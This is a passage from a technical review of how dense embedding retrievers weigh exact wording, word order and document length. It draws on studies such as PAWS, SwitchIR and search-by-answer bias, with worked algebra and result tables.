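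A simplified model shows how this could affect the score. Suppose each embedding were a weighted sum of token directions $u_i$ of magnitude 1, with weights $a_i$ in the query and $b_j$ in the document. Then

$$q^\top d = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, u_i^\top u_j .$$

An exact match pairs a direction with itself, so $u_i^\top u_i = 1$ and the match contributes the full $a_i b_i$. If "sister" and "twinned" had a cosine of 0.6, they would contribute only 60% as much at the same weights. A preference for exact wording can therefore arise simply because synonyms have similar but not identical directions, without a separate word-counting mechanism. Real embeddings don't fit this model exactly, and it doesn't predict how large the preference should be.

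### From DPR to newer retrievers

DPR is old and small, and the method does not work on every retriever. Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) report in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* that it does not produce readable lists for many models with under a billion parameters, including Contriever, E5 and GTE. The method worked on all eight embedding models they studied that were built from large language models. From "What diseases are parrots prone to?" they recovered tokens such as "disease" and "birds".

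In one example, they used LLM2Vec, a 7-billion-parameter embedding model, to compare "I really enjoyed the movie last night" with two other sentences. Its similarity was 0.821 to a sentence about not enjoying the movie last night at all, and 0.718 to one about having a great time watching a film that afternoon. The top tokens for the original sentence were mostly forms of "movie". When they added an instruction to classify emotions, the top tokens became words like "joy", and the sentence about the film scored higher (0.829, against 0.814 for the other). The words a vector emphasises can therefore depend on the instruction, though one example can't establish how common this is.

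Contriever preferred matching names in ColDeR even though its projected lists are unreadable, so an unreadable list does not mean that a model ignores wording. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for words in the token vectors before pooling instead. They left the retriever unchanged and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each token vector as 16 active features out of 32,768. About a third of the features were purely lexical. One responded to the word "bridge" in any context, such as "Covered Bridge" and "Mount Hope Bridge". Only a tenth covered close synonyms, such as "buy" and "purchase", and most of the rest covered broad topics.

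Clavié and colleagues then ran BM25 on these features as if they were words. On BEIR, BM25 with Contriever's features had an average nDCG@10 of 0.474, compared with 0.415 for Contriever's usual score and 0.245 for BM25 with features from plain BERT. Here too, retrieval training seems to have made word-like information much more useful for search.

### Matching words that the query does not contain

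Another of Ram and colleagues' examples is a question about which independent record label had southern soul as its sound. "Motown", the answer in the dataset, is among the question's top tokens. The question never mentions Motown, so the encoder must have supplied the word from what it learned in training.

Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether such guesses determine which passage scores highest, an effect they call search-by-answer bias. Their facts come from LAMA/TREx, a collection of subject, relation and object triples. For "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?", the recorded object is "India", and they drew the alternative, "Bulgaria", from the other objects that occur with the same relation.

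Before scoring any passage, they measured how strongly the retriever's network favoured one answer. They gave it the prompt "Mukul Roy is a citizen of" followed by a blank, applied the original token-prediction head, and computed

$$x = \log p(\text{India}) - \log p(\text{Bulgaria}) .$$

They kept only cases where $x$ was positive, meaning the network favoured the recorded answer, and sampled 1,000 for each of eight retrievers. Each retriever then scored two kinds of passage pair. In the first kind, both passages state the right relation, as in "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". In the second, the passage with India states the wrong relation, so "Mukul Roy died in India" is paired with "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria".

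| Retriever | Expected answer wins, same relation | Correlation with $x$ | Expected answer wins, wrong relation | Correlation with $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 0.21 | 36.6% | 0.19 |
| Spider | 66.9% | 0.29 | 40.6% | 0.22 |
| Spider-NQ | 75.0% | 0.41 | 42.5% | 0.30 |
| Spider-Trivia | 75.5% | 0.48 | 39.8% | 0.26 |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 0.29 | 38.2% | 0.13 |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 0.45 | 56.5% | 0.30 |
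| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 0.52 | 46.1% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 0.47 | 65.0% | 0.29 |

In every retriever and both kinds of pair, the score tended to favour the passage with the expected answer more strongly when $x$ was larger. For the largest model, the passage with the wrong relation scored higher 55% of the time in the half of the sample with smaller $x$ and 75% of the time in the half with larger $x$.

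This effect is different from overlap with the query's words. Neither "India" nor "Bulgaria" is in the query, so the two citizenship sentences overlap with it equally. In the second pair, literal matching should help the correct passage, because only that passage shares "citizenship" with the query. The two effects also seem to arise at different stages. The correlations were about as strong when Avigad and colleagues computed $x$ from the network before retrieval training, whereas in DPR, retrieval training made the shared words more prominent.

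The 65% applies only to cases where the network already favoured the recorded answer, and it varies greatly with the relation. For questions about a place of birth, where the competing sentences use phrases like "died in" or "used to work in", the 8B model chose the wrong relation 41% of the time and the 4B model 4%. For "instance of" questions, where the substitutes include "is part of", both models chose the wrong relation every time, though many of those substitutes are close in meaning to the original. With a correlation of 0.29, $x$ accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the scores.

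Preferring "India" may also be useful, because the sentence about Bulgaria is probably false. The preference does harm when facts change or a question has several right answers. Avigad and colleagues tested the second case with QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with many correct answers, and passages from a natural collection. All the retrievers they evaluated ranked evidence for familiar answers above evidence for unfamiliar ones. But familiar answers may rank higher because more passages are written about them.

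### Rewording the benchmark

If retrievers depend on wording, their benchmark scores should fall when someone rewords the texts. Frank and Afli (2025) tested this in *PTEB* on seven kinds of task, only one of which is retrieval. At test time, the language model Gemma 3 27B rewrote the texts, and the embedding models did the same tasks on the new versions. Frank and Afli repeated this six times for each of five embedding models.

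Scores fell by an average of 2.72 points out of 100. The largest drop, 5.79 points, was in sorting banking questions by intent, where a few keywords may reveal the category. The drop was only 1.30 on ArguAna, the English retrieval dataset, where the task is to find the best counterargument to an argument. Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 75.26 to 73.30, while EmbeddingGemma-300m rose from 29.65 to 33.05. On a Danish retrieval dataset, the average drop was 0.40.

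Frank and Afli suggest that the models, especially the high-scoring ones, rely on shortcuts in the wording. This is plausible, but a model that had seen the benchmark texts in training would also do worse on reworded versions. The rewording may also have changed some meanings. Language models rated the English paraphrases for similarity to the originals, with averages between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 5, but human raters checked only other languages. In a small comparison of three paraphrasers, Gemma's versions usually caused the largest drops. Gemma had changed the most words, which fits the shortcut explanation, but by its own ratings it had also preserved meaning the least.

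PTEB is weak evidence of a lexical shortcut in retrieval. But a small average drop does not rule one out, because a preference for exact words changes a ranking only when scores are close.

It is unclear whether better models depend less on wording. In PTEB's sentence-similarity tasks, the drop was 4.2 points for the 0.6B version of Qwen3-Embedding and 5.0 for the 8B version. *What the Query Remembers* (2026), a study of search in classical Arabic poetry, measured how well changes in word overlap predicted changes in retrieval success. On one dataset, word overlap was a weaker predictor for the more capable dense models (a rank correlation of −0.73 across nine models), but a second dataset did not show this pattern.

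### Rare words that count too little

The opposite complaint about dense retrievers is older: they miss documents that contain exactly the word the user typed. Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *Match Your Words! A Study of Lexical Matching in Neural Information Retrieval*, measured this by comparing how much a word should matter with how much it does matter to a system. For a query word $t$, with $R$ the set of relevant documents, the first quantity is the Robertson–Spärck Jones weight:

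$$\text{RSJ}_U(t) = \log \frac{p(t \mid R)\; p(\neg t \mid \neg R)}{p(\neg t \mid R)\; p(t \mid \neg R)} .$$

The weight, $\text{RSJ}_U$, is high when relevant documents usually contain the word and others rarely do. The system's weight, $\text{RSJ}_S$, uses the same formula with the system's top 100 results in place of the relevant documents. The difference, $\Delta = \text{RSJ}_S - \text{RSJ}_U$, is negative if the system retrieves too few documents with the word and positive if it retrieves too many.

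Suppose a word appears in 80% of the relevant documents and 1% of the others. With natural logarithms, the first weight is $\ln 396 \approx 5.98$. If the word appears in half of the system's top 100 documents and 1% of the rest, the system's weight is $\ln 99 \approx 4.60$. $\Delta$ is then about −1.4, so the system underweights the word.

Formal and colleagues tested models trained on MS MARCO. For a query that asks whether *Legionella pneumophila* causes pneumonia, "legionella" should have a weight of 14.85. BM25 gave it 15.08, ColBERT 13.65 and a plain dense retriever 10.63. Across all query words, the average $\Delta$ was −0.26 for the plain dense retriever and −0.07 for the stronger TAS-B. On biomedical and financial collections, which the models had not been trained on, these averages fell to −0.38 and −0.17. BM25 overweighted query words on those collections, with an average $\Delta$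 of +0.83.

Words that occurred in fewer than 10 of the more than 500,000 training queries had lower $\Delta$ in every neural model, though the test included only 42 such words. The plain dense retriever's nDCG@10 was 0.27 lower on queries with an important rare word than on queries with an important familiar one, while TAS-B scored about the same on both. Underweighting rare words therefore doesn't always lead to worse rankings.

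Ram and colleagues saw a similar problem in their token lists and named it token amnesia. For "Where was Michael Jack born?", the token "michael" ranked low in the correct passage's list even though it was in the title, and DPR failed to retrieve the passage. They then looked at questions for which BM25 had found a correct passage in its top five. The words shared by the question and the passage typically ranked much lower in the passage's list when DPR missed the passage than when DPR retrieved it.

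This evidence comes from older models, but *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) still lists rare entities, serial numbers and proper nouns as weak points of single-vector retrieval. LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the limits of single vectors, gives an extreme case. Clavié and colleagues report that BM25 placed 94.9% of the relevant documents in the top 20, while Contriever placed 2.7%. BM25 reached 51.0% when it used the features from Contriever's token vectors. Those vectors therefore contained much of the information needed to find the documents, but Contriever's single-vector score could not use it.

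### When BM25 wins on legal text

Judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union repeat set phrases and often quote earlier judgments word for word. In *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval*, Mori, Yih and colleagues (2025) used paragraphs from these judgments as queries and treated the paragraphs cited in each query as the relevant results. BM25 placed 63.6% of the cited paragraphs in its top five, compared with 61.3% for OpenAI's Ada-v2, the best of five off-the-shelf dense models. Ada-v2 did better than BM25 on three of the seven measures, including the share of cited paragraphs ranked first.

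Both systems handled word-for-word quotations well, so these did not explain BM25's advantage. When only BM25 found the cited paragraph, the query and that paragraph shared fewer three-word sequences than when both systems succeeded (42 on average, compared with 56), and the queries were slightly longer. One such query discussed both a ban on inhuman treatment and a law on arrest warrants. The citation concerned the arrest-warrant law, but four of Ada-v2's top five paragraphs were about inhuman treatment. A single vector for a paragraph on two subjects can easily reflect the wrong one more strongly, while BM25 still counts the words about the other.

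Mori and colleagues did not analyse the reverse cases, where Ada-v2 succeeded and BM25 failed. Overlap may have been even lower there, so the comparison doesn't show that BM25 is generally better at partial matches. Judging relevance by citations also helps BM25, because judges often copy words from the paragraphs they cite, which lawyers usually don't do when typing a search.

Training on the court's own judgments closed most of the gap. The top-five score of a small dense model with 33 million parameters rose from 52.1% to 67.3%, and a tenth of the data was enough to reach 64.2%. Newer general models may not need this training. *RARE* (2026) found dense retrievers ahead of BM25 in all four domains it tested, including law. But their lead on its coverage measure was smaller in law (12.1 percentage points) than on general Wikipedia text (28.2), which fits the idea that dense retrieval helps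 less when candidates closely resemble one another.

### Too much weight and too little

The evidence for too much literal matching and the evidence for too little are compatible, partly because they come from different comparisons. The two documents in a name-swapping pair have almost the same content, so even a small contribution from the name can decide which scores higher. That contribution can still be too small to find a document in a large collection. DPR had to find Michael Jack among 21 million Wikipedia passages, where thousands of others may differ from the right one by more than the name contributes.

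Training also gives words unequal weights. BM25's formula automatically gives rare words more weight, but a dense retriever has to learn each word's importance from examples, and it has few to learn from when a word appears in fewer than 10 of half a million queries. The tokenizer makes this harder by splitting unusual names into fragments that also occur in many other words. For example, "McEntire" becomes "mc", "ent" and "ire".

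In the simplified sum of token directions, a word that appears in both the query and the document adds the product of its two weights to the score. A familiar word with weight 0.5 in each adds 0.25, while a rare name with weight 0.1 in each adds 0.01. A document about the wrong person that matches the familiar words therefore loses just 0.01 for missing the name.

Ram and colleagues tested a remedy that follows from this. For each token, they computed a vector that BERT's head maps to that token alone. They added a weighted average of these vectors to each question's and passage's embedding, with higher weights for rarer tokens. On development questions from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about named entities, DPR had a correct passage in its top 20 for 50.4% of questions before the change and 65.2% after. With equal weights for all tokens, the figure was 57.7%, so about half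 of the gain came from favouring rarer tokens.

The remedy was not tested on foils, and it might well worsen results on them. The average counts every occurrence of a token, so a short document that repeats a rare name would get a large share of its added vector from that name, even if it doesn't contain the answer.

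## Sentences with the same words and a different meaning

A dense retriever scores a document higher when it shares the query's words, but shared words cannot distinguish two texts that contain exactly the same ones. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but describe trips in opposite directions. "Flights to Florida from NYC" describes the same trip as the first phrase in partly different words. All three phrases come from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of sentence pairs like these.

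Word-set overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts. The first phrase and its reversal have an overlap of 6/6, or 1.0. The first phrase and the paraphrase share only "flights", "to", "Florida" and "from", so their overlap is 4/7, or about 0.57.

A bag of words records how often each word occurs in a text and ignores the order. If $c(d)$ is that record for a text $d$, any score of the form $f(c(q), c(d))$ is the same for a phrase and its reversal, because their records are equal. BM25 has this form, so changing its word weights cannot separate the two. When the first phrase is the query, its reversal ties with an exact copy, and both score higher than the paraphrase.

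A dense retriever can in principle distinguish two sentences that contain the same words in a different order, because a transformer's token vectors reflect position and context as well as the word itself. If each word had one fixed vector, mean pooling would give both sentences the same embedding, since an average does not depend on order.

### How PAWS was built

In ordinary data, treating the same words as the same meaning usually works. Quora Question Pairs, a set of 400,000 pairs of questions labelled as duplicates or not, has only about 1,000 pairs with identical bags of words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. That leaves roughly 200 counterexamples, far too few to teach a model much about word order. Zhang, Baldridge and He produced more, using sentences from Quora and Wikipedia:

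1. A program labels each word or phrase in a sentence with its part of speech or entity type, such as "location".
2. It refills the sentence with its own words, letting a word move only to a slot with the same label. "New York" and "Florida" can trade places because both are locations. A language model picks the most natural result.
3. People correct or reject clumsy sentences, and five raters judge whether each pair has the same meaning.

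Swapping usually changed the meaning, as it did in 88% of the Wikipedia pairs. To get enough paraphrases, Zhang, Baldridge and He also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which often reorders words without changing what they say. Raters judged 95% of the resulting pairs to be paraphrases. The finished dataset has 108,463 pairs.

The original PAWS results are old and come from classifiers, which label a pair of sentences as a paraphrase or not. After training on Quora Question Pairs, a BERT classifier was right on 90.5% of ordinary Quora pairs but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs from Quora. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so it did little better than a classifier that calls every pair a paraphrase. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its accuracy on PAWS to 85.0%, with no loss on ordinary pairs. The same addition raised a bag-of-words model's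 accuracy on PAWS only from 29.0% to 30.0%.

That BERT classifier processed both sentences together, as a cross-encoder does. The BiLSTM, an older type of network, was more like a dense retriever because it encoded each sentence separately and compared the results by cosine. It improved from 34.8% to 57.6%, much less than BERT did, but it was also a weaker network.

For *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had translators put 4,000 of the Wikipedia pairs into six other languages. A multilingual BERT classifier averaged 87.2% on the translations, while the better of two bag-of-words set-ups averaged 55.2%. The classifier failed on 32 test pairs in all seven languages, and Yang and colleagues found that some of these had wrong labels.

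### Embeddings on PAWS pairs

*Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) tested 19 public embedding models on 900 English pairs from PAWS-X. The paraphrases and non-paraphrases had nearly equal word overlap, so overlap alone could not separate them. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random paraphrase pair gets a higher cosine than a random non-paraphrase pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Typical retrieval encoders scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best model reached 0.70. E5-Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.61, so size alone did not help. The test did not include Qwen3 Embedding.

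The same information was much easier to extract when a language model processed both sentences in one input. A linear classifier on the model's internal state reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96 for Llama 3, Mistral and most sizes of Qwen2.5. When the models encoded the sentences separately, a classifier given the products and differences of the two vectors reached only 0.51 to 0.62. The separate encodings still contained some of this information, since a small network that compared all the token vectors reached 0.68 to 0.87 after training on 49,000 pairs.

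AUC is an imperfect measure of search quality because it compares cosine similarities across unrelated pairs, while a retriever ranks documents for one query at a time. Triplets avoid this problem by comparing both a paraphrase and a distractor to the same original sentence.

*Sentence Smith* (2025) tests 16 embedding models on triplets in which the distractors are edited sentences. When the paraphrases came from PAWS, 15 of the 16 models scored above 0.90. With more varied paraphrases, scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. LaBSE had the highest score on the PAWS paraphrases (0.97) and the lowest on the more varied ones (0.54).

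The two tests use PAWS differently, which may explain why these scores are high and Deng's are low. PAWS paraphrases keep most of the original's words, so an edited sentence is not much closer to the original in wording than they are. A model can then pick the paraphrase without much sensitivity to meaning. Deng's matching removes this help from shared wording, and when the paraphrases are more varied, shared wording favors the edited sentence instead.

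### Triplets with an overlapping distractor

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, ran the most detailed test of this kind. Each triplet has an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ with the same meaning, and a distractor $d$ that shares many of the anchor's words but means something else. Over a set $D$ of triplets, the success rate is

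$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{dist}(a,p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a,d),\ \text{dist}(p,d)\}\,\big].$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The distance is the straight-line distance between embeddings of magnitude 1. Its square is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so a smaller distance always means a higher cosine.

This test is stricter than ranking. If the anchor is 0.5 from the paraphrase and 0.6 from the distractor, but the paraphrase and the distractor are 0.4 apart, a retriever with the anchor as its query would rank the paraphrase first, yet the triplet counts as a failure. If the three distances fell in random order, the success rate would be one third, compared with one half for a ranking test.

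The triplets come from two datasets. CounterFact contains unfinished statements of fact, and its distractors are unfinished statements of the same kind of fact about a different subject. SugarCrepe++ contains image captions, which Rizwan and colleagues used without the images. Its distractors replace or swap an object, attribute or relation. The table gives one printed example of each kind, with word-set overlaps calculated from the full sentences.

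| Change | In the anchor | In the distractor | Overlap of anchor and distractor | Overlap of anchor and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Justin Fleming was originally from | Andrew Durante is originally from | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Replace object | on the wall | on the ceiling | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Replace attribute | open pizza boxes | closed pizza boxes | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Replace relation | inside of a building | outside of a building | 0.75 | 0.33 |
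| Swap attribute | brown colored water | brown colored hydrant | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Swap objects | holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake | looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The test covered pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, but this is less impressive because a model could pass the printed example by counting shared words. The paraphrase in that example ("Justin Fleming was native to") repeats the name, so it shares more words with the anchor than the distractor does. Other triplets may well be harder, since Rizwan and colleagues chose the distractors that overlapped most with each anchor.

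SugarCrepe++ tests wording against meaning much more directly. The embedding models did best when the caption's main object changed and did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed. Rizwan and colleagues plot these results as curves without listing the values, so the order of difficulty is clearer than the size of the gaps. Their explanation is that training rewards whichever difference is easiest to use, and a change of object is easier to use than a change in who is doing what. This fits Robinson and colleagues' findings on shortcuts, but Rizwan and colleagues did not test it by varying the training data.

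### Across the layers

A transformer computes its token vectors in a series of layers. Rizwan and colleagues measured the success rate at every layer, using that layer's output as the embedding. When they averaged the token vectors, the rate often dipped around the middle of the network and then recovered. When they used only the last token's vector, the rate stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers, and only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably. Instruction-tuned models had success rates close to those of their pretrained versions up to about the middle layer, then improved faster.

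Rizwan and colleagues used a linear classifier to test how well each input token could be recovered from its vector at different layers. Recovery was easiest in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle, where failures on the triplets were most common. It improved again in later layers before dropping near the end. So two sentences with the same words can have similar embeddings even in layers where the words are relatively hard to recover.

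Scores on standard classification and retrieval tasks also dipped or stalled in the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the network suppresses surface form there before it has fully organised the meaning. Deng's results complicate this account. When both sentences were in one input, a classifier identified paraphrases best from the middle layers (layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, for example). These layers can evidently compare meanings, even though vectors taken from them summarise individual sentences poorly.

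Retrievers normally use the final layer, so the dip in the middle layers does not directly cause ranking errors. The best layer for the standard tasks was usually among the last few, but not always the final one. Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measurements shows what causes the overlap failures.

### The same meaning in different words

The reverse test asks whether a model recognises a paraphrase that shares little of the original's wording. PTEB's rewordings test this only mildly, because nobody tried to make them as different as possible. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, paid people to do exactly that. Each submission earned

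$$\text{reward} = \frac{m}{\left(1 + e^{5b}\right)^2}$$

dollars. Here $m$ is 1 if a language model judges that each sentence implies the other, and 0 otherwise. BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, supplies $b$. A paraphrase with $b = 0.5$ earns less than a cent and one with $b = -1$ earns almost a dollar.

Only 53% of 5,007 attempts at the task passed. To pass, the two sentences had to imply each other and have a BLEURT score of at most 0.5. One passing attempt rewrote "So, can we please get out of here?" as "So is it okay if we please go?"

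Nighojkar and Licato then tested a classifier built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and trained on ordinary paraphrases. The correlation between its labels and the correct ones, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.36 on a standard paraphrase set and 0.22 on the new human-written one. Training on the adversarial pairs, including machine-written ones, raised the correlation on the human-written set to 0.53. Together with PAWS, this shows that classifiers of that period relied on shared words, wrongly accepting pairs that had them and missing paraphrases that did not.

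The scoring has flaws, though. "Treatment successful." and "The treatment was succesful." received a BLEURT score of −0.87, which would earn 97 cents even though the sentences differ by little more than a spelling mistake. The automatic judge also accepted "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!" Like the original PAWS results, these results concern classifiers. The varied paraphrases in *Sentence Smith* are better evidence about embeddings, and scores also fell there when the paraphrase copied less of the original.

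### Distractors in a search

A retriever has to rank the right sentence first, not decide whether two sentences are equivalent. Deng tested this with an index of 2,222 entries built from PAWS sentences and queries that paraphrased them. For 375 of the 1,289 queries with a correct entry, the index also held a twin of that entry with swapped words and a different meaning. A BGE embedding model ranked the correct entry first for 71% of all queries, but for only 47% of those with a twin. For another 300 queries, the index held the twin but no correct entry. The system still returned an answer for 99% of these 300, even with a score threshold set on separate queries.

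The same system ranked the right entry first 86% of the time on an index of real Quora questions, which included other questions on the same topics. The large drop therefore depends on the near-identical entries that Deng deliberately added.

*When Direction Matters* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces SwitchIR, a test in which the user's request can reverse direction. One instruction is to find documents stating that signal Aurora causes response Kestrel, and another is to find documents stating the reverse. The two available documents, one for each direction, share their entities and nearly all their words. In ColDeR, by contrast, the foils win partly on length and name counts, because Fayyaz and colleagues made them short and repetitive.

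SwitchIR has a controlled set written from templates and a more natural set, which Wu and Zhang produced with a language model's help and checked by hand. Each direction comes in two wordings. The joint score is the share of document pairs for which a model ranks the right document first in all four cases.

| Model | Accuracy on single requests, controlled | Joint score, controlled | Joint score, natural |
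|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.493 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.561 | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| GritLM | 0.586 | 0.032 | 0.180 |
| Promptriever | 0.525 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| BGE-M3-ColBERT (late interaction) | 0.532 | 0.003 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3 reranker, 4B | 0.805 | 0.292 | 0.470 |

If a model prefers the same document for every request, it gets half of the single requests right but never all four. A joint score below chance therefore doesn't mean that the model reverses the directions.

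However, these models can respond to the arrangement of words in some constructions, though they mostly fail to in others. In another part of the test, one instruction is to find documents that include pricing information and exclude safety warnings, and its counterpart swaps the two. The words are again the same, but the retrievers' average joint score was 0.92 on the controlled set, compared with 0.015 for reversed relations.

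Wu and Zhang explain the failures with a short piece of algebra. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the embeddings of the two opposite requests, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ those of the documents that satisfy them. Define

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)^\top (y_1 - y_2), \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^\top (y_1 - y_2).$$

If $r$ is the model's response to the requested direction and $b$ is its fixed preference for one document, the right document leads by $r + b$ for the first request and by $r - b$ for the second. Both rankings are correct only if $r > |b|$. With $b = 0.03$ and $r = 0.01$, the leads are 0.04 and −0.02, so the model gets the second request wrong even though it responds to direction.

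They applied this to four embedding models and concluded that the main problem is that the models respond in the right direction, but too weakly to overcome the fixed preference. This describes 46% to 59% of cases on the natural set, but at most 37% on the controlled set, where both rankings were correct in at most 26% of cases. In the remaining controlled cases, $r$ was zero or negative, meaning that the change of direction had no effect or moved the scores the wrong way. These made up at least 37% of cases for every model and were more common than the weak responses.

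### From sentences to whole documents

Most of this evidence comes from single sentences or short passages. If the two sentences were in otherwise identical long documents, the algebra suggests that the shared text would shrink the difference $y_1 - y_2$, assuming mean pooling and ignoring the effect of context on the token vectors. Both $b$ and $r$ contain that difference, so they would shrink by the same factor, and the same document would still rank first. But its lead would be very small, so a slight difference in length or in how often a name occurs could decide the order.

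Real documents rarely differ only in who did what to whom. A page about flights from Florida to New York will usually mention different airports and times from a page about the return journey, and those words help a retriever tell the pages apart. Near-identical texts are more likely among contracts, product specifications and reports written from templates, where a reversed role may also matter a lot.

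A passage can also be relevant to a query without matching its meaning. For example, a timetable for the return journey may still be useful to someone planning a trip. This may explain why two small rerankers trained on MS MARCO scored only 0.55 to 0.56 on Deng's PAWS pairs, although they process both texts together. They learned to judge whether a passage suits a query, and two sentences with the same words are nearly always about the same topic.

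### What training on swapped sentences costs

Embedding models can learn these distinctions. Wu and Zhang trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B on five kinds of relation, such as cause and order in time, and tested it on a sixth. Its average joint score on the unseen relation rose from 0% to 93% on the controlled set and from 10% to 70% on the natural one. The 0.6B version reached only 36% and 14%.

Training a model to distinguish these sentences can make it worse at ordinary search. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four embedding models on real search questions, with and without extra negatives that changed word order, spatial relations or negation. On NanoBEIR, a small version of BEIR, the extra negatives lowered nDCG@10 by 8% to 9% for three of the models and from 0.54 to 0.32 for the fourth, GTE-ModernBERT.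 They also lowered similarity to sentences with changed word order, but not enough to set them clearly apart.

Ralev and colleagues attribute the loss to using a single vector both to group texts by topic and to separate near-copies. The loss could also come from their training data, where each added example used an exact copy of the anchor as the positive and the altered sentence as the negative. A model can satisfy such examples by penalising any change in wording, which would hurt its ability to match a question with a differently worded answer. Using real paraphrases as the positives would help distinguish between the two explanations.

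Deng's training runs also suggest that the data contributes to the problem. After training on PAWS-X, BGE-base reached an AUC of 0.93 on held-out PAWS pairs, but its AUC on Quora questions with matched overlap fell from 0.83 to 0.69. A small cross-encoder trained on the same pairs reached 0.91 on PAWS and only 0.65 on the Quora questions. The cross-encoder doesn't compress each sentence into a single vector, so such compression cannot be the only reason the training carried over so poorly.

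## Why document length changes the score

A dense retriever has no length constant like BM25's, so the brevity bias in ColDeR must come from how the encoder combines many sentences into one vector or from the texts it was trained on. Averaging alone can favor short documents, but the penalty for length depends mostly on what the extra sentences are about. Under some conditions, longer texts score higher.

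### Averaging the evidence with everything else

Mean pooling's effect is easiest to see with whole sentences instead of tokens. Suppose a document has $n$ sentences with unit vectors $v_i$, and the document's vector $\mu$ is their average. The query's vector $q$ is also a unit vector. The evidence sentence has cosine $a$ with the query, every other sentence has cosine $b$ with the query, and any two different sentences have cosine $r$.

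The dot product of the query and the document is the average of the sentences' own scores:

$$q^\top \mu = \frac{a + (n-1)\,b}{n} .$$

The cosine also requires the magnitude of $\mu$. Squaring the sum of the $n$ vectors gives $n$ products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and $n(n-1)$ products of two different sentences, each equal to $r$. Therefore

$$\|\mu\| = \frac{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\,r}}{n}, \qquad \cos(q,\mu) = \frac{a + (n-1)\,b}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\,r}} .$$

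The table uses an evidence sentence with $a = 0.8$ and three kinds of extra text.

| Sentences in the document | Unrelated filler ($b=0$, $r=0$) | Text on the same topic ($b=0.5$, $r=0.6$) | Exact copies of the evidence ($b=0.8$, $r=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

A competing one-sentence document that has a cosine of 0.5 with the query but does not contain the answer outranks the evidence once the evidence comes with two sentences of unrelated filler. But it never outranks the document that stays on topic, whose score levels off at about 0.65 however long it gets. Off-topic filler therefore lowers the score much more than length itself does, and adding exact copies does not lower it at all.

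A longer document can even score higher. Adding a second sentence raises the score above 0.80 if that sentence's cosine with the query is more than $0.8\,(\sqrt{2+2r}-1)$, where $r$ is the cosine between the two sentences. This threshold is 0.33 if the sentences are unrelated ($r = 0$) and 0.63 if $r = 0.6$. A second sentence on the same topic ($r = 0.6$) with a query cosine of 0.5 therefore lowers the score, although it is fairly relevant. Real retrievers sometimes behave this way too. Fayyaz and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Usuha and colleagues that adding a relevant sentence to a document can lower its rank.

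These numbers are an illustration, not measurements of any retriever. An encoder processes the sentences together before averaging them, and the shared context may make their vectors more alike than if each sentence were encoded alone. CLS pooling can also give sentences unequal weight. If the evidence had half the total weight in the nine-sentence document with unrelated filler, the cosine would be 0.75 instead of 0.27. But the encoder sets these weights before any query arrives, so it can give the evidence more weight only if it has learned in training which kinds of sentences people ask about.

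### Text that changes the subject

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a theorem that rests on the same expression for $\|\mu\|$. Let $C_{\text{pair}}$ be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between a document's $k$ sentences, and $C_{\text{mean}}$ the average distance from the sentences to the document's vector. Then

$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}} .$$

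The more a document's sentences differ, the further its vector lies from them on average. With nine sentences, that average distance is 0.67 if they are unrelated and 0.20 if each pair has a cosine of 0.6. The theorem does not involve a query, so it does not show whether the vector represents the evidence well or badly.

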